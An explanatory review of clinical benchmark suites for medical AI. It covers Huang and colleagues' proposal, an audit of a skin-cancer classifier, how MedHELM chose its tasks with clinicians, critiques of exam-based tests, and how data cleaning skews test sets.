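# Clinical benchmark suites for designing, testing and evaluating medical AI

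## What a clinical benchmark suite is and why it was proposed

A clinical benchmark suite is a collection of tests for medical AI. It contains patient data, clinical tasks to perform on them, rules for scoring the results, and standards of comparison, such as how well doctors do on the same cases. Developers can use the suite to test a system before any patient depends on it and to compare its scores with those of other systems. The idea comes from computing, where engineers have compared processors and software this way for decades. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), a group of computer scientists and clinicians in China, proposed doing the same for medicine in *A new direction to promote the implementation of artificial intelligence*. They attributed the poor record of medical AI in hospitals to developers leaving out much of what makes clinical work difficult. They wanted computer scientists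 and clinicians to build the suite together so that it would include those difficulties.

### Basic terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. A small one might consist of 130 photographs of pigmented skin lesions, which a system must classify as melanomas or harmless moles, and a count of the correct answers. The photographs alone would be only a data set. *Sionna Bench* (2026), a paper on benchmarks for wireless communications, likewise says that a benchmark needs a comparison worth making and a measure of performance as well as a sample of cases. Under a widely used definition from *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), a community of researchers must also have adopted the combination as its shared way of comparing methods. By that definition, a hospital's private test set is not yet a benchmark,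 however good its cases are.

A benchmark suite is a collection of benchmarks chosen together to represent a whole field of work. A dermatology suite might combine photographs with full case histories and decisions about which patients to call back.

To score a system, the test's makers need a reference answer, the diagnosis they will treat as correct. For a skin lesion, this is usually the pathologist's biopsy finding. Researchers who study the accuracy of medical tests call it the reference standard, as in *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, a guideline for writing abstracts of systematic reviews in that field. The test's makers also need a metric, which is the measure of performance, such as the percentage of lesions a system names correctly. The baseline is the performance they compare the system's with, such as that of a group of dermatologists on the same photographs.

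Two very common metrics are sensitivity, the share of ill people whom a test classifies correctly, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom it classifies correctly. Suppose the 130 photographs show 33 melanomas and 97 moles, and a dermatologist would biopsy 30 of the melanomas and leave 80 of the moles alone. The dermatologist's sensitivity is 30/33, or 91 percent, and specificity is 80/97, or 82 percent.

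Many AI systems return a probability of disease, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a lesion counts as suspicious. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also sends more healthy people for biopsy. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds, where the curve plots sensitivity against specificity as the threshold changes. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* explains that AUC runs from 0.5 for an uninformative test to 1 for a perfect one. An AUC of 0.9 means that a randomly chosen melanoma has a 90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen mole.

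### What suites did in computing

According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, early benchmarks were programs that buyers ran on several computers to see which machine suited them best. A single program is a poor guide if the buyer's own work looks different, which is why people created suites of several programs. Huang and colleagues name three suites that they regard as successes.

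MiBench, a benchmark suite from 2001, is a set of 35 programs that represent the work of the small processors inside cars, phones and network equipment. The standard suite of the time represented desktop computers and servers. In the MiBench programs that encode speech for telephone lines, about 80 percent of the instructions were integer arithmetic, compared with at most 57 percent in any program in the desktop suite. An engineer who used the desktop suite to tune a phone chip would have tuned it for the wrong workload.

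The next suite, *BigDataBench* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2014), covers the large data systems behind internet services. The team chose search engines, social networks and online shops because these drew about 80 percent of all page views, and built 19 benchmarks around them from six real data sets. They also found that testing with small amounts of data is misleading. The rate at which a processor ran one text-search program differed by a factor of 2.9 between the smallest amount of data and an amount 32 times larger. Jianfeng Zhan is a corresponding author of both this paper and the clinical proposal, so one of the three successes is the group's own.

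The closest precedent for medicine is KITTI, a suite for self-driving cars that Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun presented in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2012). They drove a station wagon with cameras, a laser scanner and a satellite positioning unit through a mid-sized city and on country roads and highways. The laser and the positioning unit supplied reference answers for distance and movement, and paid annotators marked more than 200,000 objects such as cars and pedestrians. Their motive was similar to that of Huang and colleagues. Methods that ranked high on an established laboratory test set did worse than average on real streets.

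Huang and colleagues criticize medical AI developers for throwing out "bad data", but KITTI, one of the benchmarks they take as a model, also excluded some difficult material. Its developers cut windows and fences out of the reference data by hand because the correct distance there was ambiguous, dropped badly lit scenes such as tunnels, and for two of the tasks kept only stretches of road where nothing else was moving. This was reasonable, because hard cases often lack a reliable reference answer. That problem will be at least as common with patient data.

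### The argument of Huang and colleagues

Huang and colleagues start from the observation that AI systems were matching or beating specialists in one paper after another, while few products reached the clinic. Their table of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 31 entries, dated from March 2016 to December 2018, all in class II, the middle of the agency's three risk classes. Products that did reach patients had disappointed. Many of the treatment recommendations from IBM's Watson for Oncology were wrong. A randomized trial of computerized interpretation of fetal heart rate found no reduction in poor outcomes for newborns. When a primary care practice tried an AI system for diabetic eye disease, only 12 percent of the patients the system flagged had the disease, even though its specificity was 92 percent, which can easily happen when few patients are ill.

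The paper sorts clinicians' technical explanations into five groups: the complexity of real clinical tasks, the lack of metrics for patient benefit, unsuitable baselines, results that others could not reproduce, and systems whose reasoning nobody could inspect. AI researchers had worked hard on reproducibility and on inspecting the reasoning, but had paid less attention to the first three problems. Huang and colleagues look for a common cause of those three.

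Huang and colleagues argue that the way developers prepare data makes their tests unlike a clinic. Developers exclude diseases that resemble the target disease or occur along with it. They give each patient one diagnosis, discard incomplete or messy records, and keep only patients who had the same examinations. Then they test the system on more data of the same kind. This is a closed setting, in which every patient belongs to a category in the training data and has had the same examinations. A clinic is an open setting. Patients with the same disease go to different departments, each department sees a range of diseases, and the examinations needed vary from patient to patient. Many patients also have several conditions at once. Huang and colleagues cite psychiatric research in which 66 percent of people who had met the criteria for one disorder in their lifetime also met them for a second,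 and 53 percent of that group met them for a third.

A system developed in a closed setting does not fit into clinical practice, and it adds work for clinicians instead of saving it. A clinician must first make a rough diagnosis to find out whether the system can handle the patient, then break the case into sub-tasks and choose a suitable system for each. Huang and colleagues conclude that developers need something that shows them the real task from the start, and that a benchmark suite had done this in computing.

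The paper is a position preprint that reports no experiment and presents no finished suite. Its central causal claim rests on a close reading of one AI system and a general description of how developers work. The evidence for the gap is also weaker than the paper's tone suggests. Its table of approved devices has four entries for 2016, seven for 2017 and 20 for 2018, which looks more like a young industry growing quickly than one that is stuck (regulators have authorized far more devices since). The paper infers from the risk class that none of these products is fit for a task as serious as diagnosis, yet it lists "diagnosis" as the function of several, including one for acute bleeding in the brain. The narrower claim that developers were testing on a simplified version of the clinic still stands, and the audit is the main evidence for it.

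### The audit of a skin-cancer classifier

Huang and colleagues audit a famous skin cancer classifier. In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) assembled 129,450 images of skin lesions covering 2,032 diseases, trained an image-recognition network on them, and reported that it matched dermatologists. The audit examines the work in three stages, which are design, implementation and evaluation.

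Huang and colleagues object to the design's short list of diseases. A lesion of the outer skin could only be one of a handful of conditions, and each patient had one label, so somebody must already have made a primary diagnosis before the system could be useful. This is a fair criticism of the test, though the network had trained on a much wider range of diseases. The methods section of the original paper supports a stronger criticism than theirs. In the tests of cancer against harmless lesions, Esteva and colleagues knew beforehand whether each lesion came from pigment cells or from the outer skin, which somebody in a clinic would have to work out, and they counted only the network's probabilities for diseases of that family.

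The complaint about the implementation is that the network received only an image. It had no information on how long the lesion had been there or whether it had changed, which a dermatologist would ask about first. Esteva and colleagues acknowledged that a dermatologist's judgment draws on more than the lesion's appearance.

The objections to the evaluation need more care, because Huang and colleagues misread some of the numbers. They write that the test contained 169 malignant and 207 benign melanocytic (pigment-cell) lesions, whereas in reality malignant ones are exceedingly rare. Those figures are in fact the totals of three separate tests, one of which had no melanocytic lesions in it:

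| Test | Malignant | Benign | Dermatologists | Malignant and benign in the full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer-skin lesions, photographs | 65 | 70 | 25 | 450 and 257 |
| Melanocytic lesions, photographs | 33 | 97 | 22 | 58 and 167 |
| Melanocytic lesions, through a dermoscope (a skin magnifier) | 71 | 40 | 21 | 88 and 922 |
| Total | 169 | 207 | | |

The criticism still holds. Almost two thirds of the lesions in the dermoscope test were cancers, a proportion no clinic sees. In the larger set from which Esteva and colleagues drew these lesions, about 9 percent were cancers, and the network's AUC on that set differed by less than 0.03. The proportion of cancers therefore had little effect on the AUC, the headline metric, but it would greatly affect the share of false alarms among the lesions a clinic flags.

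The accuracies have a similar problem. Huang and colleagues report that the network "defeated the dermatologists" twice. With three broad categories of lesion, the network was right in 72.1 percent of cases and the dermatologists in 65.78 percent. With nine categories, the figures were 55.4 and 54.15 percent. The dermatologists' percentages are averages for only two people, who looked at 180 images for each task. In the nine-category task, the better of the two scored 55.0 percent, just 0.4 points below the network, whose own accuracy varied by 1.7 points. Dermatologists had labelled these images, often without a biopsy, and Esteva and colleagues call the metric "inconclusive". *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* nevertheless lists the 65.78 percent in the same row as "21 dermatologists", who never took that test.

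An audit of the system should have started with the three tests in the table, which were the main evidence. Every image had a biopsy result, and at least 21 dermatologists took each test, deciding whether to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient. The network's AUC was above 0.91 on all three tests, and for most of the individual dermatologists there was a threshold at which the network did better.

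Even so, two of the remaining objections apply to these tests in full. Although the dermatologists were asked the right question for a clinic, Huang and colleagues argue that the baseline was unfair because they had only the picture, while in practice they take a history, feel the lesion and order a biopsy when in doubt. The second objection is that nobody showed that patients would be better off, for example through fewer deaths from melanoma. Esteva and colleagues did not claim this, and they asked for further research in "a real-world, clinical setting" across the full range of lesions that doctors meet.

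Another detail in the original paper supports the audit, though Huang and colleagues do not use it. The researchers kept blurry and distant photographs for training but removed them from the test images, even though patients with cheap phones will send photographs like these.

A shared benchmark would have settled at least some of this. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* argues that the results of Esteva and colleagues were impossible to validate because they released no data and used no public benchmark. That is somewhat overstated, since the data statement from Esteva and colleagues says that the medical test sets are available from two image archives, with restrictions on the training data. But anyone who wanted to compare a rival system under identical conditions had to reassemble the test first.

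### Four components and three roles

Huang and colleagues propose a suite with four components. The data sets should come from real practice and keep the diverse and messy records that developers usually discard. The tasks should follow the course of a diagnosis, which involves different sub-tasks for different patients and continues until the result can guide treatment. The metrics should mainly reflect how much the patient benefits from the chosen treatment, with measures such as accuracy secondary. The two baselines should be the state of the art, meaning the best technical method so far, and the state of the practice, meaning what clinicians achieve with the information and methods they normally use. For the skin classifier, the second baseline would have been the performance of dermatologists who could ask questions and take biopsies.

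Definitions of a benchmark in computing, such as the one in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), generally include only data, task and metric. The proposal's most useful departure from them is to add the baseline as a component, since so much in the skin-cancer study depended on what the dermatologists were allowed to do. Its requirements for tasks and data are less unusual. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of data sets in machine learning, holds that a task is suitable for comparing competing systems if it closely matches the real use and the data represent what the systems will meet there. Much of the clinical proposal applies that rule to a field where developers were breaking it.

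Huang and colleagues give the suite three roles. Before anyone writes code, developers with no medical training can use it to understand the clinical task. During development, it serves as a simulated clinic where they can test the system thoroughly. At the end, regulators can use its indicators and baselines to make their decision. Huang and colleagues also suggest that junior doctors could use the suite's reference answers to check an AI system's diagnoses and improve their own skill. This could work for the cases in the suite, but not for the doctors' own patients.

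The roles conflict. If developers study a set of cases to learn what a clinic is like, a regulator learns little from a good score on those same cases. The suite would at least need some cases that developers never see, and the proposal does not discuss this.

### How far the comparison with computing holds

A processor is easy to benchmark. Its workload is a program that an engineer can replay on any chip as often as needed, the correct output is known in advance, and nothing the chip does changes the next item of work. This is nearly true of some medical tasks. An AI system's reading of an archived lesion photograph does not change the lesion's biopsy result, so a benchmark of lesion images works much as MiBench does.

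The comparison weakens once a system's decisions affect what happens next, a problem that self-driving cars had before medicine did. The easiest way to test a car's planning software is to replay a recorded drive and measure how far the planned path strays from the one the human driver took. It takes more work to let the software drive in a simulator, where other cars react and small errors add up. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from both methods. Across seven systems, the rank correlation between error on the recordings and driving score in the simulator was −0.36 (p = 0.43), whereas a useful error measure should give a correlation near −1. The system with the smallest error on the recordings had the second-lowest driving score.

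Newer replay scores, which measure collisions, staying on the road and progress along the route, agree much better with driving performance in the simulator. Across eight systems, the rank correlation was 0.90. Some rankings still changed. The system with the best safety score fell from third place to fifth because it drove so cautiously that it lost points in the simulator for being slow. Eight systems is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a test on recordings can be a decent substitute for a simulator test if it scores the right things. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends treating such scores as proxy evidence. It explains that the two kinds of test diverge because a replayed recording contains only situations that the human driver got into, and because replay tests often penalize a different but equally good maneuver.

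Old patient records contain only the examinations the doctor ordered and the outcome of the treatment the doctor chose. If an AI system would have ordered another scan or picked another drug, the record does not contain the result of that choice.

This can go wrong in a way that has no counterpart in processors. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer but wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, then treats only the patients with a good prognosis, who are those with slow-growing tumors. Fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients who benefited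 most.

Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 patients with slow-growing tumors and 50 with fast-growing tumors survive six months, and the model's AUC is 0.60. Under the new policy, patients with fast-growing tumors go untreated and only 30 of them survive, while the slow-growing group still has 70 survivors. Twenty more people die, but the AUC rises to 0.70 because tumor growth now separates survivors from non-survivors more sharply.

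van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this is no freak case. In their simplified setup, with a single yes-or-no patient feature and a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one, the AUC never falls after deployment if the treatment helps all patients at least a little and goes to those with the better forecast. Whether the new policy does harm depends on how it changes treatment and on how patients respond to that treatment. The model's accuracy on past records does not enter into the condition at all. So the demand that sets the clinical proposal apart, a metric that reflects the benefit of treatment, is also the one for which the successes in computing are the weakest precedent. A suite could meet it only with information on what would have happened under a different treatment, from randomized trials or from careful causal estimates.

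Huang and colleagues end with another comparison that suits their idea better. They say a clinical benchmark suite should do for AI systems what animal models do for drugs. Researchers use animals as a substitute for people to drop bad candidates early and to learn how a drug works, knowing that many drugs that succeed in animals fail in people. A suite is a better substitute in that its data come from human patients, but a worse one in that a patient record can't react to an AI system as a mouse reacts to a drug. The larger difference is that a drug that does well in animals goes on to trials in people. In the workflow that Huang and colleagues draw, a system goes from development and verification on the suite to approval by the regulator and then into the clinic, with no trial in between.

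## Choosing the tasks with clinicians

Anyone who builds a clinical benchmark suite must first decide which medical tasks to include. Huang and colleagues wanted computer scientists and clinicians to decide this together, but they had no finished suite to show how that would work. The fullest attempt since then is MedHELM, a suite for language models (the technology behind chatbots) that researchers at Stanford University and Microsoft built with clinicians' help. Clinicians influenced its list of tasks, but the available data had at least as much influence on what the suite tests.

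### What clinicians wanted automated

In *Benchmark datasets driving artificial intelligence development fail to capture the needs of medical professionals*, Blagec, Kraiger and colleagues (2022) measured how well benchmarks matched what clinicians wanted. They searched the literature up to November 2020 and catalogued 450 data sets for software that processes medical text. Of these, 205 met their definition of a benchmark, which required a clear scoring method and data that other researchers could at least request. Only 18 tested tasks that a clinician or patient would do, such as finding an answer in a medical record or writing a radiology report. Another 117 tested technical skills that a clinical system might need for such tasks, such as extracting information from a document.

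They then compared the catalogue with an earlier study, in which one of their team and a colleague had looked at which work activities health professionals most wanted automated. Of the 15 most wanted activities that text software might help with, ten had no benchmarks. Writing reports ranked first and had three. Entering patient data into computers and developing treatment plans ranked second and third, and had none. Processing X-rays and other medical images had the most benchmarks but ranked last of the 15.

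These figures predate the current generation of language models. They also exaggerate the gap somewhat, because Blagec and colleagues left out data that hospitals do not share, which they found a lot of clinical AI research uses. But the pattern is believable, because developers start with the data they can get, and public collections of X-rays are easier to find than public collections of insurance paperwork. Some of the benchmarks were also poor tests of the tasks they did cover. Blagec and colleagues found that some medical image tests had questions unlike real clinical work, such as "What is not pictured in this image?", and others had software-generated questions that made little sense.

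### The objection to exam questions

Once language models could answer questions in plain English, researchers tested them on medical licensing exams, which were readily available. MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US exam, became a standard test, and the best models now answer nearly all of its questions correctly.

Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues argued in a 2025 editorial that these exams distract from the real question. In an interview for the Science News article *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Raji explained that hospitals want language models to summarize conversations, draft prescriptions and talk to patients, and the exams test none of these tasks. The exams also cover what physicians know but leave out the knowledge of nurses and other staff. In Raji's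 view, researchers use them mainly because they are easy to download and run, and the resulting optimism has influenced decisions to use the models on patients. Raji said that multiple-choice questions do not indicate actual performance even for human doctors.

Exam questions are useful because each has an agreed answer and takes almost no effort to score, and a model that fails the exam seriously lacks knowledge. But failure is only informative while some models still fail. In a recent MedHELM release with 13 models, Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA* lists the exam questions as saturated, meaning that leading systems score too high for the test to separate them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM EHRSQL* lists a more practical task as not saturated for the same 13 models. In that task, a model turns a question about patients into a query that a hospital database can run.

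Results from BRIDGE, a benchmark from the Mass General Brigham hospital group, also show that a model's exam score is a poor guide to how it will do on clinical text. *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports that top models can score about 92 on medical exams, but the best result on BRIDGE's tasks, which use clinical notes, case reports and consultations, was 44.8 percent. The exams and BRIDGE are different kinds of test, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure anything in particular.

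### How the MedHELM team drew up its list

*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-level list of medical tasks. A task is a single action, such as proposing a list of possible diagnoses. Related tasks form a subcategory, such as supporting diagnostic decisions, and each subcategory belongs to one of five broad categories.

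Bedi and colleagues took their first tasks from a review of published tests of language models in health care, rather than from watching clinicians work. They then reorganized these with one clinician into 98 tasks in 21 subcategories. The review is an odd place to start, because they also cite it as evidence that existing tests are too narrow. It found that 64 percent of evaluations concentrated on licensing exams and diagnosis, and only 5 percent used real patient records. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, adds that clinicians, administrators and informatics researchers helped gather uses for the models.

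The draft then went to 29 practicing clinicians from 14 specialties, who filled in a survey of about half an hour. In the first part, they sorted the 21 subcategories into the five categories. In the second, they rated how completely the list covered routine medical work, from 1 (very few tasks) to 5 (all of them), and suggested changes. The average rating was 4.21, and the clinicians left 107 comments. The team used these to rewrite definitions and extend the list to 121 tasks in 22 subcategories:

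| Category | Example of a task | Who does the work | Subcategories | Tasks | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | Propose possible diagnoses | Physicians, nurses, other practitioners | 4 | 30 | 12 |
| Clinical note generation | Write a discharge summary | Clinicians, scribes, documentation specialists | 4 | 19 | 6 |
| Patient communication and education | Draft a reply to a patient's message | Clinicians, care coordinators, patient educators | 5 | 28 | 8 |
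| Medical research assistance | Match patients to a clinical trial | Researchers, epidemiologists | 5 | 25 | 6 |
| Administration and workflow | Generate billing codes | Administrators, office staff, billing specialists | 4 | 19 | 5 |

The comments are the best evidence that the clinicians' involvement mattered. The list grew from 98 tasks to 121, a large change, and the developers would presumably have missed most of the additions on their own.

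Bedi and colleagues highlight the sorting exercise, in which clinicians put subcategories into the intended category 96.7 percent of the time. Each of the 29 clinicians sorted 21 subcategories, so only about 20 of the 609 placements went elsewhere. This shows that the categories are clear, so a hospital looking for results on note-writing will know where to find them. The team reads too much into the result in taking it as a sign that the list captures how health professionals think about their work, because the clinicians sorted labels they had been given. Some of the sorting can't have been hard. The draft had a category called "clinical documentation", and three of the four subcategories in that group in the final list begin with the word "documenting".

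The 96.7 percent agreement also doesn't show that the tasks matter. The survey did not cover how often clinicians do each task, how long it takes or what happens to a patient when someone gets it wrong. In the earlier study that Blagec and colleagues used, health professionals said which activities they most wanted automated, so that list had an order of priority, which MedHELM's lacks. The agreement doesn't show that the suite tests the tasks well either, because the clinicians sorted task names and did not look at test cases.

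The panel was also narrow. An earlier preprint by Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) reports that 26 of the 29 members worked at Stanford and nine were in internal medicine. There was one pediatrician, one psychiatrist and one emergency physician. All 29 were physicians, although nurses, scribes and billing specialists do much of the work on the list. Physicians can probably tell whether a list of diagnostic tasks is complete, but it is less clear that they know what is missing from a list of billing tasks.

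### From 121 tasks to 37 benchmarks

To turn the listed tasks into tests, the team had to specify the material the model receives, the instruction, the scoring method and usually a reference answer for each test case. In the test of billing code generation, for instance, the model receives a clinical note from a hospital database and has to produce the diagnosis codes. The score depends on how well its codes match those on record.

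The 2025 preprint had 35 benchmarks, and the published suite has 37. The team reused 19 existing benchmarks, made five from medical data that nobody had yet used for benchmarking, and wrote 13 new ones, mostly from health records that it keeps private. Many of the new ones fill the kinds of gaps Blagec and colleagues had found. They include tests on referring patients to a specialist, writing instructions for after a procedure, and spotting information in a teenager's record that parents should not see.

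BRIDGE's developers instead started by reviewing the clinical text data that researchers could access, then derived 87 tasks from it. Every task therefore has data, but kinds of work that leave no accessible data can't appear. With MedHELM's method, such work is at least on the list, so anyone can see that a test is missing or thin.

Bedi and colleagues say that the suite covers all 22 subcategories, but 15 of them have only one benchmark each, while the other seven share the remaining 22. They acknowledge that this limits what anyone can conclude about the 15. Administration tasks, for example, include scheduling staff, managing inventory and corresponding with insurers. Going by the descriptions in the preprint, three of the five administration benchmarks are about referrals (to a hospice, to ear, nose and throat specialists, and to one particular clinic), one is about billing codes, and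 one asks a model to answer verification questions from earlier notes. None of them tests staff scheduling or inventory management, so a hospital can't use the administration score to judge software for those jobs.

Some benchmarks also test something easier than the task they stand for. In two of the 12 clinical decision support benchmarks, the model reads a note about a child with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In one, it reports whether the clinician recommended training for the parents, and in the other, whether the note records monitoring for side effects. Both could be useful for checking the quality of care, which is on the list of tasks. But the model makes no decision about the child, and someone who sees only the category score could easily think it does.

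Between the preprint and the published paper, the team added two benchmarks, MedQA and MedMCQA, both sets of medical exam questions. The suite already had two sets of multiple-choice knowledge questions, so tests of this type now make up a third of its decision-support benchmarks. The additions are defensible, because answering medical questions is one of the 121 tasks and readers expect to see MedQA. But they go against the argument the project started from, that exams are a poor substitute for clinical work.

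### Scores, costs and the leaderboard

The main score in MedHELM is the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons with other models that a model wins across all benchmarks. Every benchmark counts equally, so the choice of tasks also determines how much each topic affects the score. The ADHD test on parent training, for example, counts as much as the test on medical calculations. In the preprint, DeepSeek R1 led with 66 percent and o3-mini had 64. In the published version, which includes two extra exam sets, both have 66 percent.

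Bedi and colleagues tested nine models, the newest of them from early 2025, so the scores are a record of that time and not a description of current systems. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows:

| Category | Lowest and highest model average |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.63–0.77 |
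| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 |

The team suggests that the difference arises because models are good at producing free text and have seen little administrative data in training. This may well be right, but a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is how the answers were scored. Language models graded the answers in all six note-writing benchmarks on a five-point scale, whereas the administrative benchmarks required the exact answer or the right billing codes. A grade of four out of five for a readable note is not equivalent to getting four out of five referrals right. It is therefore safer to compare models within a category than to compare scores between categories.

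Running the suite is cheap by medical standards, with published estimates of $805 to $1,850 per model. In their preprint, Bedi and colleagues estimated the cost of one leaderboard update, with nine models and 35 benchmarks, at $11,739. These figures are upper limits, because the team assumed that every answer would be as long as the rules allow. Grading accounts for much of the cost. For the cheapest model, GPT-4o mini, answering all the questions cost $39, and having other models grade the free-text answers cost $766. The estimates do not include the time of the clinicians who helped to build the suite.

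The leaderboard has lagged behind new models despite that low price. The latest standings on record are from Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first as of* (2026), a question on a forecasting site. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5, then six months old, was first with a win rate of 0.703, and OpenAI's o4-mini was second with 0.697. GPT-5's win rate is not directly comparable with the 0.66 of the earlier leaders, because a win rate depends on which other models are compared. The leaderboard of *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* had grown to 107 models by April 2026, compared with 13 in the MedHELM release.

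MedHELM's list of tasks may still change. On the page for the September 2026 version, its developers ask users whether to add subcategories for HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, and invite hospitals to contribute private data sets. Contributions from elsewhere would help broaden the suite, because its panel came mostly from one university.

### Finding tasks from actual use

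Asking a panel is only one way to involve clinicians. Raji recommends interviewing them about how they work and collecting the questions people ask a model during a trial period. Raji also wants hospitals to publish inventories of the AI products they use and explain how these fit into daily work. Test designers could then base tasks on what happens in hospitals, including uses of AI that nobody had thought to list.

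Another Stanford project, MedArena, lets clinicians supply the tasks themselves, so no committee has to guess what they want to ask. According to Stanford HAI, clinicians log in through a professional network or with their national provider number, type in any medical question, and choose between answers from two randomly selected models. The site combines these choices into a ranking. This method favors the kinds of questions people type into a free chat website, which are unlikely to include a patient's full record or a month of billing. Clinicians can also prefer a wrong answer, and they may not recognize the error because they have less reason to ask questions they can already answer.

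### An audit of 56 medical benchmarks

MedHELM put more work into its tasks than most benchmarks do. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rated 56 medical benchmarks for language models against MedCheck, its own checklist of 46 criteria. The criteria cover a benchmark's design, data collection, scoring, validation, documentation and upkeep. A language model read each benchmark's paper and documentation and proposed a score of 0, 1 or 2 for every criterion. Three language-processing researchers with experience in clinical informatics then reviewed the scores and settled disagreements by discussion.

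Half of the benchmarks did not use any formal medical standard, such as the international codes for diseases. Only 21 of the 56 were based on highly realistic scenarios, and 30 made a convincing case that they covered the knowledge or skills they were supposed to test. The main shortcomings were these:

| Shortcoming | Benchmarks, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| No test of how the model handles uncertainty | 51 |
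| No test of robustness, such as to altered inputs | 50 |
| Nothing done about contamination (test cases in a model's training data) | 49 |
| No clear plan for maintenance | 45 |
| Data not diverse or representative enough | 37 |
| No clear data audit or expert review | 31 |
| No attention to safety and fairness in the design | 25 |
| Only one aspect of performance scored, such as accuracy | 19 |

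Chen and colleagues blame developers' habit of putting academic convenience before clinical use, preferring exam questions to data from real clinical work. Raji made the same complaint earlier, but Chen and colleagues support it with counts.

The counts deserve some caution. The raters worked only from public documents, so a team that consulted clinicians without writing about it would lose points. The three reviewers also started from a language model's scores, which may have influenced them. Some criteria matter much more than others. A benchmark for replies to patients' messages has little need for disease codes, and a guideline on how to cite the benchmark earns as many points as evidence that scores are related to clinical performance. This is probably why MedQA still got 55 percent of the possible points, despite having almost every flaw the audit criticizes. HealthBench got 87 percent.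 These problems are less likely to explain the figures for uncertainty and robustness, since developers would normally mention such tests in their paper.

One of the 46 criteria is whether qualified medical experts helped to develop the benchmark. None of them asks the same about patients.

### Who is missing

The "joint" construction that Huang and colleagues described involves two professions. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, argue that this leaves out most of the people medical AI affects. Patients, communities and frontline clinicians rarely help decide what benchmarks measure, so benchmarks measure what institutions and developers care about, such as diagnostic accuracy and speed. Patients may care more about whether a system communicates well, respects their culture and leaves room for human contact.

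They cite two reviews. In one, only 30 percent of studies on putting AI into practice had meaningfully involved patients or community members in designing the evaluation. In the other, which covered 10,880 publications on AI in health care, 21 reported any community involvement, and only one study had involved community members while the model was being designed. Neither review was specifically about benchmarks, and the second counted every kind of publication, including many that would not normally involve a community panel. So there is no good figure for how often patients help design benchmarks. Benchmark developers probably don't do much better than the rest of the field, though, and MedHELM's survey included no patients.

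One reason to choose benchmark tasks with clinicians rather than patients is that clinicians use most of these systems. A physician reads a suggested diagnosis, decides what to do about it, and can judge better than a patient whether it is useful. This reasoning is reasonable for much of clinical decision support and note-writing. Clinicians are also easier to recruit and already know the work.

Relying on clinicians works less well for the other categories. More than a fifth of MedHELM's tasks, 28 of 121, are about communicating with patients, and there the patient is the reader. This category also had the highest scores, which include grades for clarity given by language models. The team checked a sample of these grades against clinicians' grades, but a physician may find instructions clear that a frightened patient with little schooling can't follow. In the test on teenagers' confidential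 information, too, the people concerned might disagree with clinicians about what should stay private.

Even in decision support, patients have a stake in how a task is defined. Bielick and colleagues give the example of systems that predict how ill people are from how much health care they use. People with poor access to care use less of it, so these systems underestimate how ill they are. Someone who has struggled to get an appointment is more likely to notice this than a clinician on a panel.

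Bielick and colleagues argue that patients should have a great deal of power. They want community members to share decisions about what counts as success, and they suggest advisory boards that could veto model updates. A veto makes sense for a system that a hospital is about to use on its own patients, but it is less clear who would hold one over a benchmark that developers download all over the world. They do allow participation to start later in exploratory work, such as developing new methods on existing data, as long as communities have a say before anyone deploys the system.

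Even a short survey of nurses, billing staff and patients would improve the choice of tasks. MedHELM's survey took each physician about half an hour and led to 23 more tasks. In the same half hour, the people who do the billing or read the discharge instructions could have said which of those tasks give them the most trouble.

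## Building test data that resemble real patients

Huang and colleagues wanted test records from ordinary practice, including the ones developers normally exclude. Every exclusion changes what the final score means, sometimes by a lot, though developers often have good reasons for it. A patient with two diseases is hard to label, for example, and software that reads brain scans can't assess a patient who never had a scan.

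### What cleaning removes

Leaving out diseases that resemble the target disease makes a system look more specific than it is, because a diseased eye is easier to tell from a healthy one than from an eye with some other problem. Leaving out mild and early cases makes the system look more sensitive than it is. Medical statisticians call this spectrum bias, which occurs when the test set covers a narrower range of patients than the clinic does. Test sets also tend to omit rare diseases, because a handful of cases is too few to train or score a system on.

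If a patient has several illnesses but the test's makers record only one, they will mark a system wrong for correctly naming another. This would happen often in psychiatry. Huang and colleagues cite research in which 41 percent of people who had met the criteria for three disorders also met them for a fourth.

Dropping incomplete records removes patients who were too frail for a scan, lived far from a scanner, or had a doctor who saw no need to scan them. The patients who remain had thorough examinations, often because a doctor already suspected the disease.

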